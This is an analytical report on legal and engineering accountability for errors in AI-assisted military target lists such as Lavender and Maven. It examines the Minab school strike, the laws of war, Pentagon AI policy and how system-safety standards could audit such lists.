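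Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The treaty doesn't define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it said it understood the presumption about people to apply only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a list known to be 10 percent wrong puts every name on it in doubt.

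The presumption also depends on someone having doubts. It clearly covers a working school, but the staff who kept revalidating the Minab site apparently believed it was part of a naval base. The duty to cancel an attack has a similar weakness, because it applies only once the error is apparent. Just Security, which counts three missiles on the school compound, asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first and the last. If the crews had programmed all three in advance and nobody was watching, nobody could have noticed the error in time to stop the later ones.

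| Duty | Does it bind the United States and Israel? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target (Article 57) | Yes, as customary law | How much checking is feasible |
| Cancel if an error becomes apparent (Article 57) | Yes, as customary law | How hard staff must look for errors once they have approved a target |
| Presume civilian status in doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | Lawyers dispute its exact customary form | How much doubt is enough |
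| Review new weapons (Article 36) | Lawyers dispute this | Whether target-list software counts |

The Pentagon long denied that customary law included a presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual*, which now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### No error rate, audit or notice

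None of these articles sets a maximum error rate, requires audits of target lists, or gives people a right to know that they are on one. Article 57 requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. But a civilian who is warned to leave an area isn't told that the force has mistaken him for a fighter, and the warning gives him no way to correct the record.

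The law judges each attack separately, and a permitted error rate of 10 percent could look like permission to attack one civilian for every nine fighters, which is a good reason not to set one. But without a set rate, a commander who learns that a tenth of a list is wrong has no specific rule on whether to stop using it, recheck every name or carry on. The best legal argument for rechecking is that an officer who knows the list contains many errors and has time to look for them hasn't done everything feasible if he or she relies on it without rechecking.

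Israeli case law comes closer to requiring an audit. In a December 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army needs well-founded information before it attacks a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. The court also required an independent investigation after the attack into whether the army identified the right person. It added that compensation may be appropriate if the army harmed an innocent civilian.

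The six Israeli officers said the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets, which is hard to reconcile with this ruling. The army could reply that the ruling concerned civilians who take part in fighting, whereas it considers members of Hamas's military wing fighters whom it may attack at any time. But that reply assumes that Lavender had marked the right people, which an investigation would need to establish.

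Other duties to investigate usually begin with an allegation. Just Security describes a duty under customary law to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and a US military instruction that requires staff to report and investigate possible violations. There is no allegation to investigate if nobody reports a death, or if the force has not yet attacked the person it wrongly marked.

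### Whether weapons reviews cover target lists

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has reviewed new weapons since the 1970s under its own policy, which applies whether or not Article 36 reflects customary law.

The phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon" and could plausibly cover using software to decide whom the air force should consider bombing. Lavender and Maven could therefore require review even if a government argued that they are not weapons because they don't fire anything. The review would then have to consider how officers use the list as well as how the software works, since checking for 20 seconds is a very different method from checking for two days.

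Even a careful review might become outdated, because officers can leave the program unchanged but lower the score at which someone becomes a target. This may add thousands of civilians to the list, and Article 36 doesn't specify whether it requires a new review. The article also doesn't require the state to publish its findings, so outsiders may never learn what error rate the reviewers accepted.

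### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the update kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

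On an ordinary reading, the directive doesn't cover Maven, because Maven only supports a person's decision. But a lawyer could argue that Maven and the missiles it helps direct count as one semi-autonomous weapon system. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, show them to an operator and rank the selected ones, and the military defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment.

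If so, the directive's testing standards would apply to Maven, but the special review by senior officials would not, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of that review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had required the review or the department had waived it for any that did.

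In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 policy within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the disagreement this caused over whether the military has adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could create risks for US troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was due in early September, but public accounts don't establish whether the Pentagon completed it on time, so this analysis of Maven's status applies to the 2023 text.

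Analysts disagree about how much the directive's definitions need to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon still applies the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although software increasingly determines what they attack. It proposes that the directive cover any software that commands a weapon and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter wording instead, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

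The CSIS definition would still exclude a target list that a person approves, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. Elsewhere, CSIS suggests covering any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include Lavender and Maven. Finding civilians who were wrongly marked would require something like this broader definition, because the narrower one applies only after the military has removed the person who is supposed to catch these errors.

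### The Pentagon's AI policy of 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for contracts that allow the military "any lawful use" of the AI it buys. A supplier that accepts such terms can't add its own limits on how staff use the software to choose targets, so gaps in the law matter more. In March the deputy secretary made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a more permanent place in the Pentagon's plans and budget.

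NSPM-11 has stronger requirements for accountability than for targeting. CSIS reports that it makes every level of command accountable for AI and requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. For target lists, this could be demanding, because a force can't monitor the results without finding out whether the people it killed were fighters. But the published descriptions don't mention a required error rate or an investigation of each strike, so commands could also satisfy the requirement by monitoring whether the software is running properly.

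The Pentagon also has guidelines on responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office. Officials acknowledged that some AI projects don't closely follow the guidelines. The survey covered development projects, including weapons that use AI to recognise targets, so it doesn't show how well commands check their target lists.

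### European and international texts

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping, human oversight and appropriate accuracy for high-risk AI systems. But Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. The exclusion would not cover a police force's use of the same software for ordinary law enforcement.

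In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't specify how a force should test a target list. Treaty discussions in Geneva have focused on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so they mostly leave out software that suggests targets for a person to approve.

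A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 is broader and covers decision-support systems. Governments that endorse it agree that their own defence personnel should be able to audit the data and design of military AI. This is the closest any of these international texts comes to an audit duty, but it is voluntary and gives outsiders no access. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed another non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

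### When a mistake becomes a crime

An attack can violate the law of war without being a war crime. The experts who analysed the Minab attack largely agree that it violated the law. Just Security, Human Rights Watch and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute criticise the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take the required precautions. Just Security adds that attacking a school also violates, on its face, the duty to distinguish civilian from military objects. The United States takes a narrower view, under which it is enough to believe reasonably and in good faith that the target is lawful. Even on that view, it may be unreasonable to rely on old data for a site that staff could have checked.

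They disagree more about criminal liability. Just Security concludes that the known facts fall well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The relevant offence is intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and even gross negligence is not enough. Bo agrees that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff neither intended to attack civilians nor consciously accepted the risk.

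Part of this disagreement is about the state of mind required for a war crime. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully". In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word in 2003 to include recklessness but not negligence. Human Rights Watch also treats reckless violations as possible war crimes, and Amnesty International (2026) said that a recklessly launched indiscriminate attack must be investigated as a war crime.

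Recklessness also depends on what the staff knew. Bo relies heavily on how clearly recent images showed a school, with painted walls and sports fields. But if the staff never examined those images, they are better evidence of carelessness than of awareness of a risk. CNN's report that commanders bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence is potentially stronger evidence of recklessness, and neither analysis considers it. An alert attached to the Minab site would be much stronger evidence than a general notice that many Iranian records were old.

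In the testimony from Gaza, officers said they knew the remaining checks would not catch a civilian man marked in error, which would give a prosecutor some evidence that they were aware of the risk. But if Lavender was right 90 percent of the time, an officer could argue that each target was probably a fighter. The prosecutor would also have to identify particular civilians whom the army attacked because they were wrongly marked.

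The United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the International Criminal Court. The court has asserted jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine joined in 2015, but it has no comparable basis for investigating Minab. US prosecutors could use the federal war crimes statute. However, Just Security notes that the statute excludes collateral damage and deaths in lawful attacks, and lets the secretaries of defence and state give their views on a prosecution.

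It suggests a military charge of dereliction of duty instead. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the person intended to attack a school. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, however, and civilian analysts may have maintained the old record. The failure at Minab also involved many people over more than a decade. The analyst who noticed the school did write a note, and each later reviewer could say that someone else was responsible for the database.

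Calling the strike a mistake is therefore a defence against the charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but not against the charge of failing to verify the target. Lawfare reports that Hegseth and other officials said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school, which addresses only the first charge.

Outsiders can't resolve these disputes without the Pentagon's evidence. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law can't provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes, but Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have made a more convincing case. In November, almost nine months after the school strike, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026),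 in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still using the available evidence to assess whether the strike had violated the law.

### What commanders answer for

A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes under the doctrine of command responsibility if he or she fails to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes that he or she "should have known" about. Just Security writes that the statute requires the commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but conscious disregard is the test for civilian superiors.

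The lower standard may not make a commander liable for wrong marks, because it requires that subordinates committed a crime. If targeting staff honestly mistook a school for a naval building, they probably lacked the intent for a war crime, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The software can't count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because it can't form criminal intent.

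Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose applying command responsibility to the use of AI for selecting targets. This would put pressure on the people who decide how much time and evidence checkers get. But courts would have to find a crime by a human subordinate, or lawmakers would have to create an offence based on the commander's own failure to supervise the system. The second approach seems to suit the case of a commander who orders 20-second checks better, because the fault lies in the order.

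### States and software companies

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under rules adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). The state answers for its armed forces as a whole, so a claimant doesn't have to show which analyst or officer made the error. Human Rights Watch says the responsible government must provide full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

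Making the state pay is difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran used a treaty between the two countries to sue the United States there over the Vincennes shootdown. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The United States has since withdrawn from that treaty, so Iran would need another basis for jurisdiction in a case about Minab.

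Governments can also discipline staff and pay compensation without a court. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after misidentifying the building. It paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. That was a more concrete result than any announced for Minab, but China is a powerful country with much more diplomatic leverage than a family in Gaza or Yemen.

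Software companies face less legal risk. The International Criminal Court can try company employees but not companies, and its statute generally makes a person liable for assisting a crime only if their purpose was to help it happen. Selling software that military staff later use carelessly would rarely meet that test.

Civil claims are also difficult in the United States. Relatives of the Vincennes victims sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because US law bars such claims over wartime combat. In a 1988 case, the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some claims over design defects. To qualify, a supplier must have followed reasonably precise specifications that the government approved and warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about.

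The condition about warnings could matter to Palantir, because some Central Command staff expected Maven to find outdated records by itself. Bo puts more responsibility on the users. She writes that planners choose which datasets such platforms use, and that the platforms include functions to flag old data, so failing to set them up properly would violate the duty to take precautions. This argument depends on Maven having had those functions in February 2026, but reports of the later overhaul describe the ability to reassess intelligence and flag inconsistencies as new.

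### Whether existing law and command review are enough

The United States has argued for years in the Geneva discussions that existing law is adequate for autonomous weapons. The same reasoning can apply to target lists, because the duty to verify applies whether a target comes from an informant or a computer. US doctrine already requires legal review and a senior officer's approval, and courts-martial can punish neglect. A rule written for one kind of software could become obsolete within a few years, while a general duty to do everything feasible becomes more demanding as checking gets easier.

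This argument is strong on what the law prohibits but weaker on how anyone would detect a violation, because the adviser and the officer mostly rely on the file they are given. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, connects this problem to cognitive bias among the analysts whose work supports the legal decision.

Software can also affect how people make that decision. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence about Minab, but argues that AI targeting systems can amplify and entrench existing failures. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly questions separating human error from the software, since the software shapes how staff process intelligence.

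Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Israeli officer who called himself "a stamp of approval" had the authority to reject a target but little time or evidence to find a reason to reject it.

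A second signature on the same file would not answer the witnesses' objection. A commander could show that approval amounts to control by recording how long reviewers spent, what evidence they saw and how many targets they rejected. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the list was accurate or that nobody was really checking it, so someone would also have to test the reviewers with entries known to be wrong. Existing law permits these measures but doesn't specifically require any of them.

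### Bills in Congress

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 and adds provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. If Maven falls outside the directive, commands need no waiver to use it, and Congress gets no new information about Maven's target lists under the law.

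Later proposals go further, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes one that would also cover decision-support systems. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the magazine that the Pentagon had used many such systems to plan strikes in Iran and that the proposal would require "some kind of governance around those too". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Such measures bind the Pentagon only after both chambers pass them and they become law.

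Congress can also demand information without passing a new law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Human Rights Watch had called in March for a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from fighters and what part AI plays. Members could ask how many targets reviewers rejected before the Iran war, how many of those the software had proposed, and how many of the rejected entries were then corrected in the official database.

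## What military safety engineering would require

The law requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't specify the checks or who must answer for errors the checks miss. Military engineers have more specific rules for aircraft, ships and explosives. They list what could go wrong, estimate how bad and how likely it is, and have an official sign to accept the remaining risk. The main US standard for this is MIL-STD-882. The edition in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 text with one set of changes.

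### Hazards, mishaps and signatures

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage, and it calls that event a mishap. On a target list, a civilian's wrong mark would be the hazard, and a strike based on it would be the mishap.

Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. A catastrophic hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A negligible one could cause an injury that costs no working days, or a loss below $100,000. An improbable mishap is generally one with a chance of less than one in a million. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

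| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The severity scale reaches its highest level, catastrophic, at a single death. A strike that kills one farmer would get the same rating as the Minab strike, which killed at least 156 people, so engineers would need another measure to decide which problem to fix first.

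Engineers must then reduce the risk, starting with the most effective kind of measure. Ideally they choose a design that removes the hazard. If they can't, they alter the design, add a device that interrupts the mishap, or install a warning, in that order of preference. Procedures and training come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone when a mishap could kill. Yet vetting, legal review and the no-strike comparison are all procedures. The alerts about old intelligence on Iranian sites were warnings, which rank only one step above procedures, and commanders reportedly bypassed them.

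Each hazard goes into a tracking log with the measures chosen to reduce it, the evidence that they work and the decision to accept any remaining risk. If the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab had gone into such a log, someone would have had to resolve it or sign off on accepting the risk.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules require more senior officials to accept more serious risks. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but only the top acquisition official of the military service can accept a high one. A representative of the users must also agree to any serious or high risk. This works reasonably well for pilots, whose command can object to an unsafe aircraft, but the people who live or study in a building on a target list have no representative.

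### How much testing the software needs

Engineers can seldom estimate the chance that a program will fail, so the standard bases the testing on how much control the software has and how much harm an error could do. These are the requirements when an error could kill:

| Software control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
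| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the code |
| Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
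| No safety impact | Has no control over hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

An engineer could argue for treating Maven or Lavender as semi-autonomous, which would require the fullest analysis. "Influential" seems the natural category because a person makes the final decision, but it covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for errors with minor consequences. Software that informs critical decisions belongs one category higher, provided that several independent safeguards back it up. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, or a reviewer who reads the same folder as everyone else, is hardly an independent safeguard.

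A force that wanted to do less testing would then have to show that its human checks work. If a programme skips the required work, its manager must either pay for the work to be done or ask an official to accept the risk. That risk counts as high for the top two categories.

These categories suit conventional programs better than machine learning. Lavender's mistakes reportedly came partly from training data that labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, and an engineer could read all the code without finding that labelling error.

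### Whether a civilian death is a mishap

This applies to a target list only if a strike on the wrong building counts as a mishap. The 2012 standard limits the term to "unintentional" death, injury or damage, with an exception for some environmental harm. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) has a similar test, based on whether an event caused death, injury, illness or property damage and whether anyone intended that outcome.

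Whether US forces intended the outcome at Minab depends on how one describes it. They intended to destroy the building, and presumably to kill any Iranian military personnel inside, but as far as anyone knows, they didn't intend to kill schoolchildren.

When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the department treats this as a mishap, even though the crew usually means to destroy the object on its screen and is wrong about what the object is. By the same reasoning, a strike on a school that staff mistook for a naval building is also a mishap. The instruction lists 21 exemptions, including harm caused by an enemy, but none for civilians killed in a US attack. Its stated aims include protecting "the public" from the department's activities.

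A Pentagon lawyer could answer that the instruction mostly covers the department's own people and property, and that a separate instruction covers civilian harm. The department probably reads it that way. The argument from friendly fire is also weaker for bystanders whose deaths planners predicted and accepted, because those deaths were not a surprise.

The 2023 changes added civilian harm to the standard but did not resolve the question. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists a new definition of civilian harm and a new example of requirements that engineers must write into a system's specifications, but no change to the definition of a mishap. The Pentagon's 2022 reform plan had called for this update in a single action about future weapons, and its examples included a way to abort a missile after launch.

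The new example lets the Pentagon require a supplier to limit wrong marks, whether or not a wrong mark can cause a "mishap" under the definition. Engineers could examine the target records and the analysts as well as the software, because the standard counts data and personnel as parts of a system. But the standard binds a supplier only if the contract includes it, and the published accounts of Maven don't mention the standard.

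In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, Pentagon engineering officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) named AI targeting tools and no-strike databases among the areas where engineering could reduce civilian harm, though they set no requirements. DeLuca (2024) also reported 62 gaps in the standard and plans for a new edition if the department approves one. A new edition could state whether killing a misidentified civilian is a mishap.

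### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The next day an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

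A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado carried a transponder to identify it as friendly, but the board found no evidence that the transponder had answered any signals during the flight. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited view of other air traffic. They believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and less on false alarms.

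The Army reacted quickly but incompletely. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews began keeping their launchers on standby, so that a person had to ready them before the system could fire. On 2 April, a false missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the crew obeyed. The officer had apparently not meant the order as permission to fire.

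In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had also successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. It blamed the failures on poor identification equipment, weak links with other sensors, and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. The coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units. The board pointed out that this created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone.

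The board recommended better identification, a shared picture of the airspace and more operator control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, argued in 2017 that technical fixes were not enough, because supervising an automated system takes deeper training than most crews receive.

### When a force's own people die

The Department of Defense requires two investigations of every friendly-fire incident. A legal investigation establishes the facts and can lead to discipline. A separate safety investigation looks for ways to prevent another incident. Its investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality, and the department wants them to have no stake in the result whenever possible.

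An incident that harms friendly troops requires two investigations. Commands must also assess reports of civilian casualties, but a full investigation is optional. In May 2026, Central Command reported one active civilian casualty investigation for the whole war with Iran.

Incentives partly explain the difference. A flaw that killed one pilot may kill another, so aircrews and their commanders want to know the cause. Dead aircrew also have families and colleagues whom the military can't easily ignore. In the Tornado case, an allied government could hold its own inquiry. When the dead are civilians on the other side, the military may not know it made a mistake.

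Friendly-fire investigations are an imperfect model, however. Britain took almost 14 months to publish its findings on the Tornado, longer than the nine months that have passed since Minab. In an instruction, the Pentagon assigned Joint Forces Command to keep a database of the causes of friendly fire. The Pentagon closed that command in 2011 but still assigned it the job when it revised the instruction in 2019.

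Investigating every civilian death twice would take many people, especially after a campaign of 13,000 targets. The Pentagon could start with a safety investigation of each strike in which the intended target turned out to be civilian. These cases most resemble friendly fire and are the most likely to reveal a mistake that affects other entries on the target list.

### Safety cases and Britain's AI rules

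Britain's Ministry of Defence requires the people responsible for a system to make a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. For a target list, the main claim might be that fewer than one entry in a thousand is wrong when staff use it to plan strikes on fixed sites. Supporting claims would be that the records are current and that reviewers notice when a building has changed use. Each claim needs its own evidence, which an independent reviewer can challenge.

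Tying the argument to a stated use would prevent some of the mistakes described earlier. Evidence that software can pick out couriers for surveillance wouldn't justify using it to choose people to attack. A sample taken at one Lavender threshold wouldn't justify using a lower one.

A safety case can also be done badly. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. They had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and the exercise had turned into paperwork. The staff who kept revalidating the Minab site may have trusted an old target record for a similar reason.

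Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to every defence project that includes AI, even software that only suggests targets. That makes it wider than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The ministry requires "meaningful human control" and judges a system by how it works, so it publishes no list of acceptable systems. It also wants senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their organisations. Each major organisation in the ministry had appointed such an officer by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

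The ministry admits that the directive is in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying the directive. The second part of the rules, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams developing AI with the ministry.

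### Two people and two kinds of evidence

US nuclear weapons are subject to stricter human checks than target lists are. At least two authorised people must be present wherever someone could gain access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Two officers must also act together to launch a land-based missile, using switches too far apart for one person to operate.

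The main safeguard in the two-person rule for nuclear weapons is that the second person can recognise a mistake. A second signature on a target file would lack that safeguard if the officer signing it saw only a name and a score. The rule also works only if people follow it. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because several people had skipped required inspections.

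The two-person rule is designed mainly to stop accidents and unauthorised acts. If both people receive the same false information, they may agree on the same wrong action. The US military therefore compares data from different types of sensor when it receives a warning of nuclear attack. In November 1979, a training scenario caused screens at its warning centres to show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert. This practice is probably a better model for target lists than the two-person rule, because the reviewers of the Minab school needed different evidence more than they needed another reviewer.

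### A worked example: a civilian building listed as military

If engineers applied MIL-STD-882 to a list of 13,000 fixed sites, the hazard would be a civilian building listed as military, and the mishap would be an attack on it. The severity would be catastrophic because people could die.

If 1 percent of the entries are wrong and the force attacks them all, the chance of a mishap is 1 in 100 for each entry. In the standard's sample probability bands, that is "probable", so the risk is high. An error rate below 1 in 1,000 would make a mishap "remote", but the risk would still be serious, and the list could still contain up to 13 civilian buildings. Only a rate below one in a million would reduce the risk to medium. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim that the rate is that low would take about 3 million checks with no errors found, more than 200 times the number of entries.

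The engineers would next list the causes. An analyst may have given a whole compound one entry before part of it became a school. A building's use may have changed since anyone last checked it. Someone may have entered the wrong function code, or recorded a correction in a tool that doesn't update the main database.

They would then ask what evidence each barrier relies on:

| Barrier | Main evidence | Could it miss the error for the same reason? |
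|---|---|---|
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Target folder and the agencies' own intelligence | Yes, if the agencies have nothing newer |
| Legal validation | Target folder | Yes |
| No-strike comparison | Protected sites found by their codes in the target database, plus outside reports | Yes, unless someone has reported the site |
| Casualty estimate | Recent imagery, but the folder's description of the target | Yes, for the target itself |
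| Review just before the strike | Target folder and any new imagery | Yes, if staff don't compare the imagery |
| Final identification | Location, sight or signals | Yes, if it confirms only that this is the listed building |

One bad record can cause most of the six barriers to fail. Suppose four barriers each miss 20 percent of the 130 wrong entries. If they fail independently, all four will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, which is less than one entry. If three of them rely on the same record and always miss the same entries, those three work as one barrier, and all four will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, which is about five buildings.

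The most basic requirement is a source record for every entry that lists a building as military. The record should show who described the building that way, what evidence they had, when that evidence dates from, and which later reviews merely repeated the description. A reviewer could then see, for example, that five approvals all rest on one observation from 2013.

Each entry also needs an expiry date. US commands already limit the age of the intelligence behind a target, but a planner can apparently meet that limit by reapproving old information. Under a stricter rule, only new evidence of the building's use would extend the expiry date, and the software would block expired entries from strike plans. In the standard's terms, the block would replace a warning with a device that interrupts the mishap.

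Following the rule would take a lot of staff time, but it would be possible. If each entry took half an hour, renewing the whole list every 90 days, the same limit set in 2015 for imagery used in casualty estimates, would take 6,500 hours each quarter, or full-time work for about 13 analysts. A force could reduce this work by renewing only the entries it expects to use soon, but it would then need staff to renew the rest at the start of a war, when they are busiest.

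Other requirements follow from the remaining causes and the shared record:

- Each building in a compound has its own entry, so that fencing off a school doesn't leave it with the status of the base.
- A recorded doubt from any analyst suspends the entry in every connected system until a named officer resolves it.
- At least one reviewer identifies the building from new imagery or local information before seeing how the list describes it, which also reduces automation bias.

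The engineers would still have to show that these measures work. They could add records of known schools and clinics, mislabeled as military, to a test copy of the list and count how many reach a strike plan. If they add 300 and none do, staff can be reasonably confident that the checks miss fewer than 1 percent of similar errors. Other kinds of error, such as marking a civilian who is carrying a fighter's phone, would need their own tests.

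### Whether safety rules fit a weapon

Engineers have applied MIL-STD-882 to weapons for decades, even though the standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death and weapons are built to kill. They try to stop a bomb from exploding in storage, on the aircraft or in the wrong place, not to make it harmless. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is likewise meant to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. A targeting system is supposed to direct force at military targets, so it has failed when it sends a missile to a school, even if the missile flew perfectly.

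If commanders have deliberately defined an armed group's clerks as militants, a system that marks a clerk is working as intended. Lawyers and political leaders, not safety engineers, should settle any dispute over that definition.

Enemies also adapt, unlike worn machine parts. They move into schools, use civilians' phones and learn which signs the software uses to identify targets, so last month's error rate may not predict next month's. The standard requires engineers to reassess risks when a system's users, software or missions change, but in a war those changes could happen every week.

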